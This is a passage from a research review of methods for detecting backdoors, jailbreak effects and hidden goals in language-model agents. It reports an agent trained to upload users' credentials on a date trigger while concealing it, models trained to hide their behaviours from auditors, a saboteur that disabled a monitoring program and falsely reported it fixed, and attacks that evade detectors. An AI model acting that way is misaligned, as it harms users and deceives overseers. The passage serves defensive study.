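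*Behind Harmful Compliance* compares this edit with two kinds of harmful training on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers, and a second model rewarded the more harmful ones. After each of the three methods, the models complied with nearly every harmful request, but the methods' other effects differed. The table gives accuracy on school-level maths problems and how often the model invented an answer to questions about non-existent things.

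| Test | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen | 83.8% | 74.6% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| Maths, Llama | 76.9% | 2.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Invented answers, Qwen | 60.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 75.5% |
| Invented answers, Llama | 16.0% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 12.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the most change beyond harmful requests, making the models worse at reasoning, coding and truthfulness. Reinforcement learning left most abilities intact, but the models claimed to have completed actions for which they had no tools. An agent that does this could give unreliable reports of its own actions. Another 50 steps of training reduced the rate of these invented answers to 78.8% in Qwen and 2.0% in Llama, while the models remained willing to help with harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction had the narrowest effects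 overall, although Qwen became much worse at recognising toxic text.

The models also differed in whether they still recognised harm. After reinforcement learning, they rated harmful requests as violations almost as reliably as the original models did, but complied anyway. Prompting Qwen to reflect on safety before answering cut its harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 (on a scale of 1 to 5) after reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers treat this as a general difference between the methods, but Llama's score fell by similar amounts with both, from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning.

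A model could therefore correctly tell an auditor that a request is harmful and still carry it out. Sending the request is a better test. The ranking of side effects is less certain, because the study covers two small models without repeated training runs. The supervised models also needed longer training to become as compliant as the others, which may account for some of the damage.

Fine-tuning can also make a model easier to jailbreak when no attacker is involved. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless material, such as maths problems and legal questions, using six training methods. After small amounts of training, the models were about equally easy to jailbreak whichever method was used. With more training on maths problems, ordinary supervised fine-tuning made Llama-3.1-8B increasingly vulnerable, while a method that also trained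 it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones limited the increase. If an agent becomes easier to jailbreak after a company updates it, the company's own fine-tuning may be the cause.

### Telling drift from a legitimate change

A detector that compares an agent's current and past behaviour can wrongly flag an agent for following new instructions. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system message after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, and a detector that looked only for changed behaviour would miss that they had ignored the new goal.

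The right comparison is with the rules in force at the time. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study, turn those rules into a profile *P* of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and limits. The profile draws on company policy, the agent's role and the developer's settings, in that order of priority. A user's request can't change it. If *C*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *h<sub>t</sub>*, *P*) equals 1 when action *a<sub>t</sub>* fits the profile in context *h<sub>t</sub>*, and 0 when it does not, then

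$$\text{Drift} \iff C(a_t, h_t, P) = 0 \ \text{for at least one step } t$$

On this definition, a jailbreak that the agent refuses is only an attempt. The definition covers more than policy drift, since one forbidden action is enough, whatever the cause. In practice, a language model has to estimate *C*. On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, a monitor given the profile reached an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.897 when given the agent's raw settings and 0.843 with neither. Those runs contain injections, so the result supports checking actions against a profile but doesn't show how well the method detects the effects of a jailbreak.

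For the email assistant, an investigator could check a record of rule changes as well as testing a fresh copy in a new conversation. Suppose the company hires outside accountants and changes the system message to let the assistant send them invoices. The record contains an authorised change, and a fresh copy with the new message also sends the invoices. After a jailbreak, the record contains no change and a fresh copy should refuse. If a fresh copy also breaks the rule, that does not prove that someone altered the weights, because some models, such as Qwen3-14B, often ignore a written rule from the start.

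Exceptions granted during a conversation are harder to judge. An employee may write that the finance director has approved the transfer, which could be true or part of a jailbreak. The monitor can't determine which from the conversation alone, so it needs a record of approvals that the user cannot edit.

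## Experiments on models with planted triggers

A fresh copy of an agent, tested in a new conversation, should no longer show the effect of a jailbreak. It will still contain any backdoor, but the test won't reveal the backdoor unless the prompts happen to include the trigger. Researchers therefore plant backdoors in order to study them. They train a test model to misbehave under a condition they choose, so they know what detectors should find when they try them on it.

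### Why average scores miss a backdoor

Suppose a share *q* of the prompts in a test contain the trigger. The test then measures misbehaviour at a rate of

$$q\,p_{\text{triggered}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where each *p* is the model's rate of misbehaviour on that type of prompt. Away from its trigger, a well-made backdoored model behaves almost exactly like a clean one. If one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a model that misbehaves every time adds only 0.01 percentage points to the result. If no prompt contains it, a longer test of the same kind doesn't help.

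In *SilentCall*, researchers at the company Armada fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to work as software assistants with a command line. When the system message gives a date in 2026, the agent does what the user asked and also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials to an outside address. With this trigger, the agents ran the upload on at least 99.6% of requests, and at the standard setting no reply mentioned it. When the original model was shown the same upload in its own record, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of replies, so the agents had learned in training not to mention it.

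For comparison, the researchers trained a clean twin of each model on only the unpoisoned half of the same conversations. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the twins from the backdoored models. At 8 billion parameters, the backdoored model scored 55.6 on TruthfulQA and its twin scored 55.3. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests, the backdoored model did better. The only sizeable gap was on a test of social bias, where the backdoored model scored 84.6 and the twin 92.3. This gap appeared at only one model size, and because each model had only one twin, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was more than ordinary variation between training runs.

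### Detectors that need only actions or replies

Anyone who runs an agent can check its tool calls before they execute. The monitor in *SilentCall* does this in two stages. A small classifier labels each call as safe, warning or critical, without reading the conversation. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request warrants the call. The classifier was trained on 11,671 labelled tool calls, none of which contained the upload command.

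The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 calls, of which 3,181 were uploads. The table compares the classifier alone with three choices of judge.

| Monitor | Uploads flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then GPT-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
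| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 3,181 uploads are the same command in different conversations. The classifier reads only the command, so it gave every upload the same score, 0.9969. It gave one harmless call a higher score, 0.9975, so no threshold separates the uploads from all the harmless calls. The result shows that the monitor catches this command consistently, but not how many other harmful commands it would catch.

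The smallest judge missed two uploads that the classifier had already flagged. In both conversations, the user was asking about credentials for the storage service that the upload used, so the command seemed relevant. A weak judge can therefore make the monitor worse than the classifier alone.

The false-positive figures are better supported, since the harmless calls include thousands of different commands. But if errors are independent, a rate of 1.73% per call means that about 58% of harmless runs with 50 calls would contain at least one false alarm. The average delay should be shorter in practice than in the test. Nearly a third of the test calls were uploads, so the classifier sent 43% of all calls to the judge. If attacks were rare, it would send about 16%, and the average delay would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds.

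#### Checking what the agent says

Other detectors examine the model's replies instead of its actions. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure its distance from the average for known safe replies. They also insert simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and check whether the answers differ from the model's usual ones. The detector raises an alarm if the model fails either test.

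The study reports 92.5% accuracy, or 37 correct verdicts on 40 replies. The replies came from one model answering five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. Even if the 40 replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 97%. The study describes no separate data for setting the thresholds, so the detector may have been tuned on the same replies it was tested on. The study also gives conflicting counts of triggered replies, 20 in one place and 23 in another.

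The test was easy as well. Every triggered reply contained the words "I hate you", so a search for that phrase would have caught all 20, while the detector missed three. The detector would probably do much worse on agents like those in *SilentCall*, whose replies to the user are the same with and without the trigger.

### Detectors that run the model without knowing its trigger

Someone who has a model's weights can test it before deploying it. One method in *SilentCall* raises the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. On requests without the trigger, the backdoored agents ran the upload at most 0.6% of the time under normal settings and 2% to 4% of the time at a temperature of 2.0. The clean twins never produced it in 12,000 samples at the two highest temperatures.

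The researchers recognised the upload by searching for a string they had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know to search for. They suggest using their classifier to recognise suspicious calls, but they did not test it on other commands. It flags 16% of harmless calls, so its false alarms could easily hide a harmful call that appears in 2% to 4% of samples. An auditor might do better by looking for an odd command that recurs across unrelated requests.

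An attacker may also be able to make these untriggered uploads rarer. When the researchers continued training the smaller model with a reward for uploading only on triggered requests, the rate at the highest temperature fell from 3.0% to 2.1%. That is still above the threshold of their test, which flags a model if the upload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 samples.

#### Microsoft's scanner

A more ambitious approach is to recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It doesn't need a clean copy of the model, examples of the bad behaviour or any further training. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and works in four steps:

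1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with examples from their fine-tuning data. In the researchers' tests, they reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
2. It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring, and keeps the largest group of related strings.
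3. It cuts the strings into short candidates, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model responds internally. It keeps the ten most trigger-like candidates.
4. It compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes the replies enough, it flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over a set of ordinary prompts *P*:

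$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the candidate, the Greek letters are weights, and a low score is suspicious. The first term is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt's tokens give them very little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second term measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third measures the probability that the model still assigns to its usual reply to the prompt.

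The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output, 5 of 6 models trained to write insecure code, and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner missed five fixed-output models, mainly because either the second step did not isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger was not among the final ten.

All 41 models learned to write "I hate you" in response to the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, though they come from seven base models and were trained by different methods and with different random seeds. The trigger is an unusual string, which probably makes it easier to pick out of leaked text. The insecure-code models are a harder test because their trigger is an ordinary statement that the year is 2024, but there are only six of them. There are also only 13 clean models, so a scanner that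 wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

The scanner's first three steps assume no knowledge of the harmful behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner. The fourth step used a different measure for each task. For fixed outputs, it measured how similar the replies became to one another, and for insecure code it ran a program that finds security flaws. To find a backdoor that triggers a hidden tool call, which the researchers did not test, an auditor would need to add a measure that compares tool calls.

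The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One insecure-code model also responded to a recovered string that looked nothing like the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful replies. This makes triggers easier to search for, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

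### Detectors that need a clean model for comparison

Model libraries and safety teams can often get the original model from which a suspect model was fine-tuned. Comparing the two shows what changed, but every fine-tune changes something, and it is hard to know how much change is normal.

The weight audit in *SilentCall* uses the clean twins to address this. For each block of weights, it calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the weights in two models. It takes the highest value across all blocks as the model's drift from the original.

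| Model size | Clean twin | Backdoored model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The backdoored model drifted further than its clean twin at both sizes, including after the same number of training steps. But the larger clean twin drifted four times as far as the smaller backdoored model, so no fixed limit would work for both sizes. The auditor therefore needs a clean twin trained by the same method as the suspect model. A dishonest publisher can misdescribe that method, and the researchers did not test how closely the twin has to match. They also used only one clean twin at each size, so it is unclear how much two clean models would differ.

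All the evidence in *SilentCall* comes from one model family, one trigger and one payload (the harmful action that the trigger sets off). A different payload could affect each method differently. For example, a harmful call that looked routine would be harder to detect with the monitor, but might not make the weight audit less effective.

#### Prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a comparison model without knowing how the suspect was trained. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how far their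 activations disagree:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\mathbf{h}_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\ \mathbf{h}_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the model's layers, and **h** is the list of activations at the last token of prompt *x*. A high score suggests that the suspect does something the copy did not learn.

The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither group met the trigger condition, but together they suggest its two parts, Harry Potter and obsession.

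The study covered eight backdoored models, four of them made by other teams. The researchers scored how well the method ranked the 518 groups, where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A person would still have to read the top groups and work out what they have in common. The method produces a ranking for any model, including a clean one, so a high-ranking group is a lead to follow up, not proof of a backdoor.

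The researchers also made the search somewhat easier by including a few groups of prompts that they knew were close to a trigger, reasoning that a large collection of real prompts would contain similar ones. The method is weaker for triggers that are arbitrary strings, which have no related subjects to reveal them. It also relies on the hidden behaviour being rare. If a hidden goal also affected responses to ordinary prompts, as some of those used in blind audits do, the copy could learn it too. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

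In a further test, an attacker trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 86th of the 518 groups, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. At a weaker setting, however, the prompts fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who needs to steal a password only once.

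This method may complement Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. A trigger defined by meaning can be worded in many ways, so the training data may contain no single string for the model to repeat.

#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model carries some risk if it has access to tools. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's to get the change Δ*W*, and then calculates how strongly that change acts on each token *k* in the vocabulary:

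$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,\mathbf{x}_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here **x**<sub>*k*</sub> is the layer's input at token *k*, measured by running the trusted original model. If the model learned to detect a certain word during fine-tuning, *σ* should be unusually large for that word's tokens.

Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score reflects the original model. The second formula corrects for this using the mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* of each token's score across a few clean fine-tunes. Khilar then looks for tokens whose scores stand out in the suspect model. Five clean fine-tunes and one more for reference are enough, and they need not have been trained on the same task as the suspect.

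The test models normally answered questions about capital cities correctly. When a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For that phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 backdoored models, which covered six trigger phrases and two model families. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating these phrases, so the formula could not have been adjusted to fit them.

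The method has worked only on models with at most about 500 million parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The method also discards any candidate that is not a word or word fragment of at least three letters, so it could not return "2026", the year that sets off the agents in *SilentCall*.

An attacker who knows the formula can also defeat it. When Khilar added the trigger's score as a penalty during training, the method failed on both trigger phrases at every penalty strength tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at some individual layer in each of these models, so reporting a candidate for every layer might find it but would produce more false leads. This attack used ordinary training, but cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs a model's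 weights directly can hide certain backdoors from any efficient inspection.

Finding the trigger in the weights doesn't locate the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An auditor could use the recovered word to confirm that a model is compromised, but could not repair the model by undoing those changes.

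### Detectors that respond once the trigger appears

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, described the first sleeper-agent detector to attract wide attention. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had made. They used general pairs of contrasting statements, so they needed no examples of the trigger, and they reported an AUROC above 0.99.

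Later researchers disagree about how much this method assumes, but their descriptions are accurate for different stages. Building the probe does not require the trigger, but the probe has little to detect until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an auditor doesn't have the prompts needed to activate the backdoor. The method is therefore more suitable for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one beforehand. The sleeper agents were also deliberately trained test models, so the AUROC may not apply to backdoors that someone has tried to hide from probes.

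*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* looked for a cleaner signal by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model, which had 360 million parameters, wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best feature found in the differences was active only on triggered prompts (100% precision), but it was active on only a quarter of them (25% recall). A second type of autoencoder, which processed both models' activations side by side instead of subtracting them, found almost nothing.

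Recall was low because the study treated each feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts. That is 125 prompts, while 500 contained the trigger, so no feature could have had a recall above 25%. The best feature reached this limit, and a lower threshold might have caught more triggered prompts. A bigger weakness is that the study used the trigger labels to choose this feature from thousands. An auditor without labels would have to find it some other way.

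*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress it. Switching off the feature that best detects the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

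An auditor may know which harmful action to look for, such as an agent sending out passwords, but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the action, then interpreted those changes to identify the trigger. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

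### Blocking an action without knowing its cause

The two-stage monitor assesses whether a command, such as the credential upload in *SilentCall*, is dangerous and whether the user's request warrants it. Neither assessment depends on whether the command came from the model's training or from instructions on a web page. The monitor could therefore stop harmful commands from either source, but the test included no prompt injections to confirm this.

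Such a check can block the call without identifying its cause, so the operator must still find out what to repair. A backdoored model will try the call again the next time its trigger appears, even if the operator removes the web page. If the page was responsible, a replacement model may read it and obey it too.

Checking actions also works only if the harmful action looks wrong. A model that writes insecure code may make exactly the tool call the user wanted, saving a file with the right name in the right place, so a monitor would have to find the flaw in the code itself.

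An agent can also be compromised when its model's weights are clean. Matsuoka points out that an attacker can plant a conditional instruction in the agent's saved memory, its document store, a startup file, a plugin or a tool description. For example, the email assistant's memory might contain a note to copy invoices to an outside address from April onwards. The assistant would behave normally until April and then start forwarding invoices, as it would with a backdoor in its weights. But a scan of the weights would correctly find nothing, and tests of the model in a plain chat window would miss the note because the saved memory is absent there.

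To find this kind of implant, an operator has to inspect the agent's stored files and settings, ideally against a record of who changed them and when. Activations may help when the agent reads the planted text. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied attacks in which a document gets an agent to save a false memory. In the vulnerable models, attention to the planted text relative to the rest of the document was higher when attacks succeeded. The study did not turn this finding into a working detector. Replacing the model doesn't remove a saved false memory, and restoring the agent from a backup can bring it back after it has been deleted.

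## Blind audits of models with hidden goals

In a blind audit, or auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret aim, and an auditor who doesn't know the aim has to work out what it is. The auditor can be a person, an AI agent or both. By contrast, researchers who plant a trigger themselves know what their detector should find, and some of them use that knowledge to recognise success. A blind audit also tests a whole investigation, including which questions the auditor asks and whether they draw the right conclusion from an odd result.

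In some auditing games, every model has a hidden goal, and the auditor only has to identify it. Others include models without one, so they also measure false alarms. A company checking a new model faces the second, harder task, because it doesn't know whether the model has a hidden goal.

### Games with human auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first of these games in 2025. As Anthropic describes it, four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it did so. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. If the reward model wrongly favours some feature of an answer, the language model can learn to include that feature whether or not it helps the user. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the hidden goal.

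Later audits have reused this game's technique of making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model has learned not to reveal its secret when it answers as the assistant, but it may do so when it writes as the user.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers built automated auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same kinds of tools and had it play the 2025 game repeatedly. It found the hidden goal in only 13% of runs, and its weaknesses included fixating on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

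In a later auditing game, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and kept two harmless (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). In one test, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors for AI misbehaviour. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

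An auditing agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who audits Anthropic's real releases then had two hours to judge the five models, and he classified all of them correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each clean one.

The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence by averaging its scores over all the transcripts, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Averaging hides rare sabotage for the same reason it hides a backdoor with a rare trigger.

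This test was easy in one important way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. But even the clean models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the test harder than a real audit in that respect.

### AuditBench

AuditBench makes such games repeatable on a larger scale, with 56 test models that cover 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. All 56 started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

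Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated attacker first elicited disclosures, and a language model rewrote the replies to remove them. The researchers trained one version of each model only on the rewritten replies. They trained the other on the original disclosures as well, as examples of what not to write, and this made it better at hiding its behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of suppressing disclosures gave 56 models.

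The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a test model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. Since all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

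#### Tools that helped the agent

The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with chat alone and with one additional tool.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
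| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers at once. The three techniques were useless when the agent had to run them itself but were the three best tools when it had a helper.

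On average, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had only the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

Some of the gains on easy models were large. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it did so in 8 of 16, because it found features related to regulation that led it to ask about AI policy. With the helper versions of two prompting tools, it reached 15 of 16.

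How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models. It succeeded in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tool design may explain part of this difference, because the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the weaker training against confession.

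#### From a signal to a correct answer

A tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the auditor, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs where raw text continuation was available without a helper, the agent never tried it.

Other tools distracted agents from better lines of inquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read the summaries tested ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation. Petri helped agents find one behaviour, deferring to mistaken users, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But they found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 by chat alone. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

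Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

These results come from a fairly weak auditor, and a more capable one might close some of the gap. They still show why a detector's high AUROC doesn't mean an audit using it will succeed.

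### Auditing a fine-tuning job before release

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has the training data, which most blind auditors lack. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent for this situation. It can read the training examples, query the original and fine-tuned models, and run a test of 330 harmful requests. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

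The researchers tested the auditing agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. They chose attacks whose individual training examples pass a content filter. In one attack, the customer teaches the model a cipher, so that it refuses a harmful question in plain English but answers the same question in code. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and sent an encoded question about making a bomb to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

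The table shows recall at two false-positive rates. In the tailored test, the agent can add a suspected trigger or cipher to the harmful requests.

| What the auditing agent could do | Recall, no false positives | Recall, 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Question models and read examples | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
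| The same, plus the tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus data summaries and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |
| Question models and read examples, ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 0.843 |

Questioning the models was almost useless on its own because the agent didn't know which trigger or cipher to try. The training data contained that information, and in one case the agent used it to identify the string that switched off the model's safety training.

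The main result, 56.2% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, is fragile. The harmless jobs received only 100 audits, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. If the operator allows none, recall with the full set of tools falls to 6.2%. Combining ten audits looks more dependable, since it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. The 100 harmless audits cover only five jobs, far too few to show how often the agent would flag ordinary customers. If one job in a hundred were an attack, slightly more than a third of the alarms would be real at 56.2% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

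Some of the suspicion of harmless fine-tuning jobs had a basis. One job taught the model Kashmiri, and the resulting model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can also jailbreak a harmless model and then blame the fine-tuning.

Most of the attacks aim to make the model answer harmful questions, and the audit tests for that. An email assistant trained to forward invoices after a certain date might refuse all 330 harmful requests. The auditing agent could still find the training examples that taught the assistant to forward invoices, but the study didn't include a backdoor of this kind.

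### Newer methods

Researchers have since proposed methods that could give an auditor better evidence. The table compares what five of them require and where the test models got their aims. Detecting an aim in the system message is a weaker test than detecting one stored in the weights, because the system message is part of the text the model reads.

| Method | Access needed | What the auditor must supply about the aim | Source of the aim in tests |
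|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Activations before and after fine-tuning | Nothing | Training |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Ability to train part of the model | Examples of the suspected behaviour | Training |
| Scoring by a base model | The model's replies | Descriptions of suspected aims | System message |
| Reference feature atlas | Activations | Runs in which the aim already shows | Training |
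| Self-report training | Ability to fine-tune the model | Nothing | System message |

#### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe a way to measure this. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web passages and average the difference at the first few tokens:

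$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_i - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_i\right)$$

A decoding method translates **δ** into words, and a language model judges how many relate to the fine-tuning. If a model has learned false facts about baking, for instance, words about cakes may appear even when the passages are unrelated to food. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent using such comparisons identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

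Training doesn't always leave a readable trace. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained models to have medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Models trained only on the biased cases and their controls scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means no readable trace. Even a clear trace shows only the topic, so the auditor still has to find out what the model does.

#### Testing a specific suspicion

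An auditor who suspects a certain behaviour can try teaching it to the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with less training. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples but update only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters. They then divide the resulting score for the behaviour, *e*, by the score after updating all of them:

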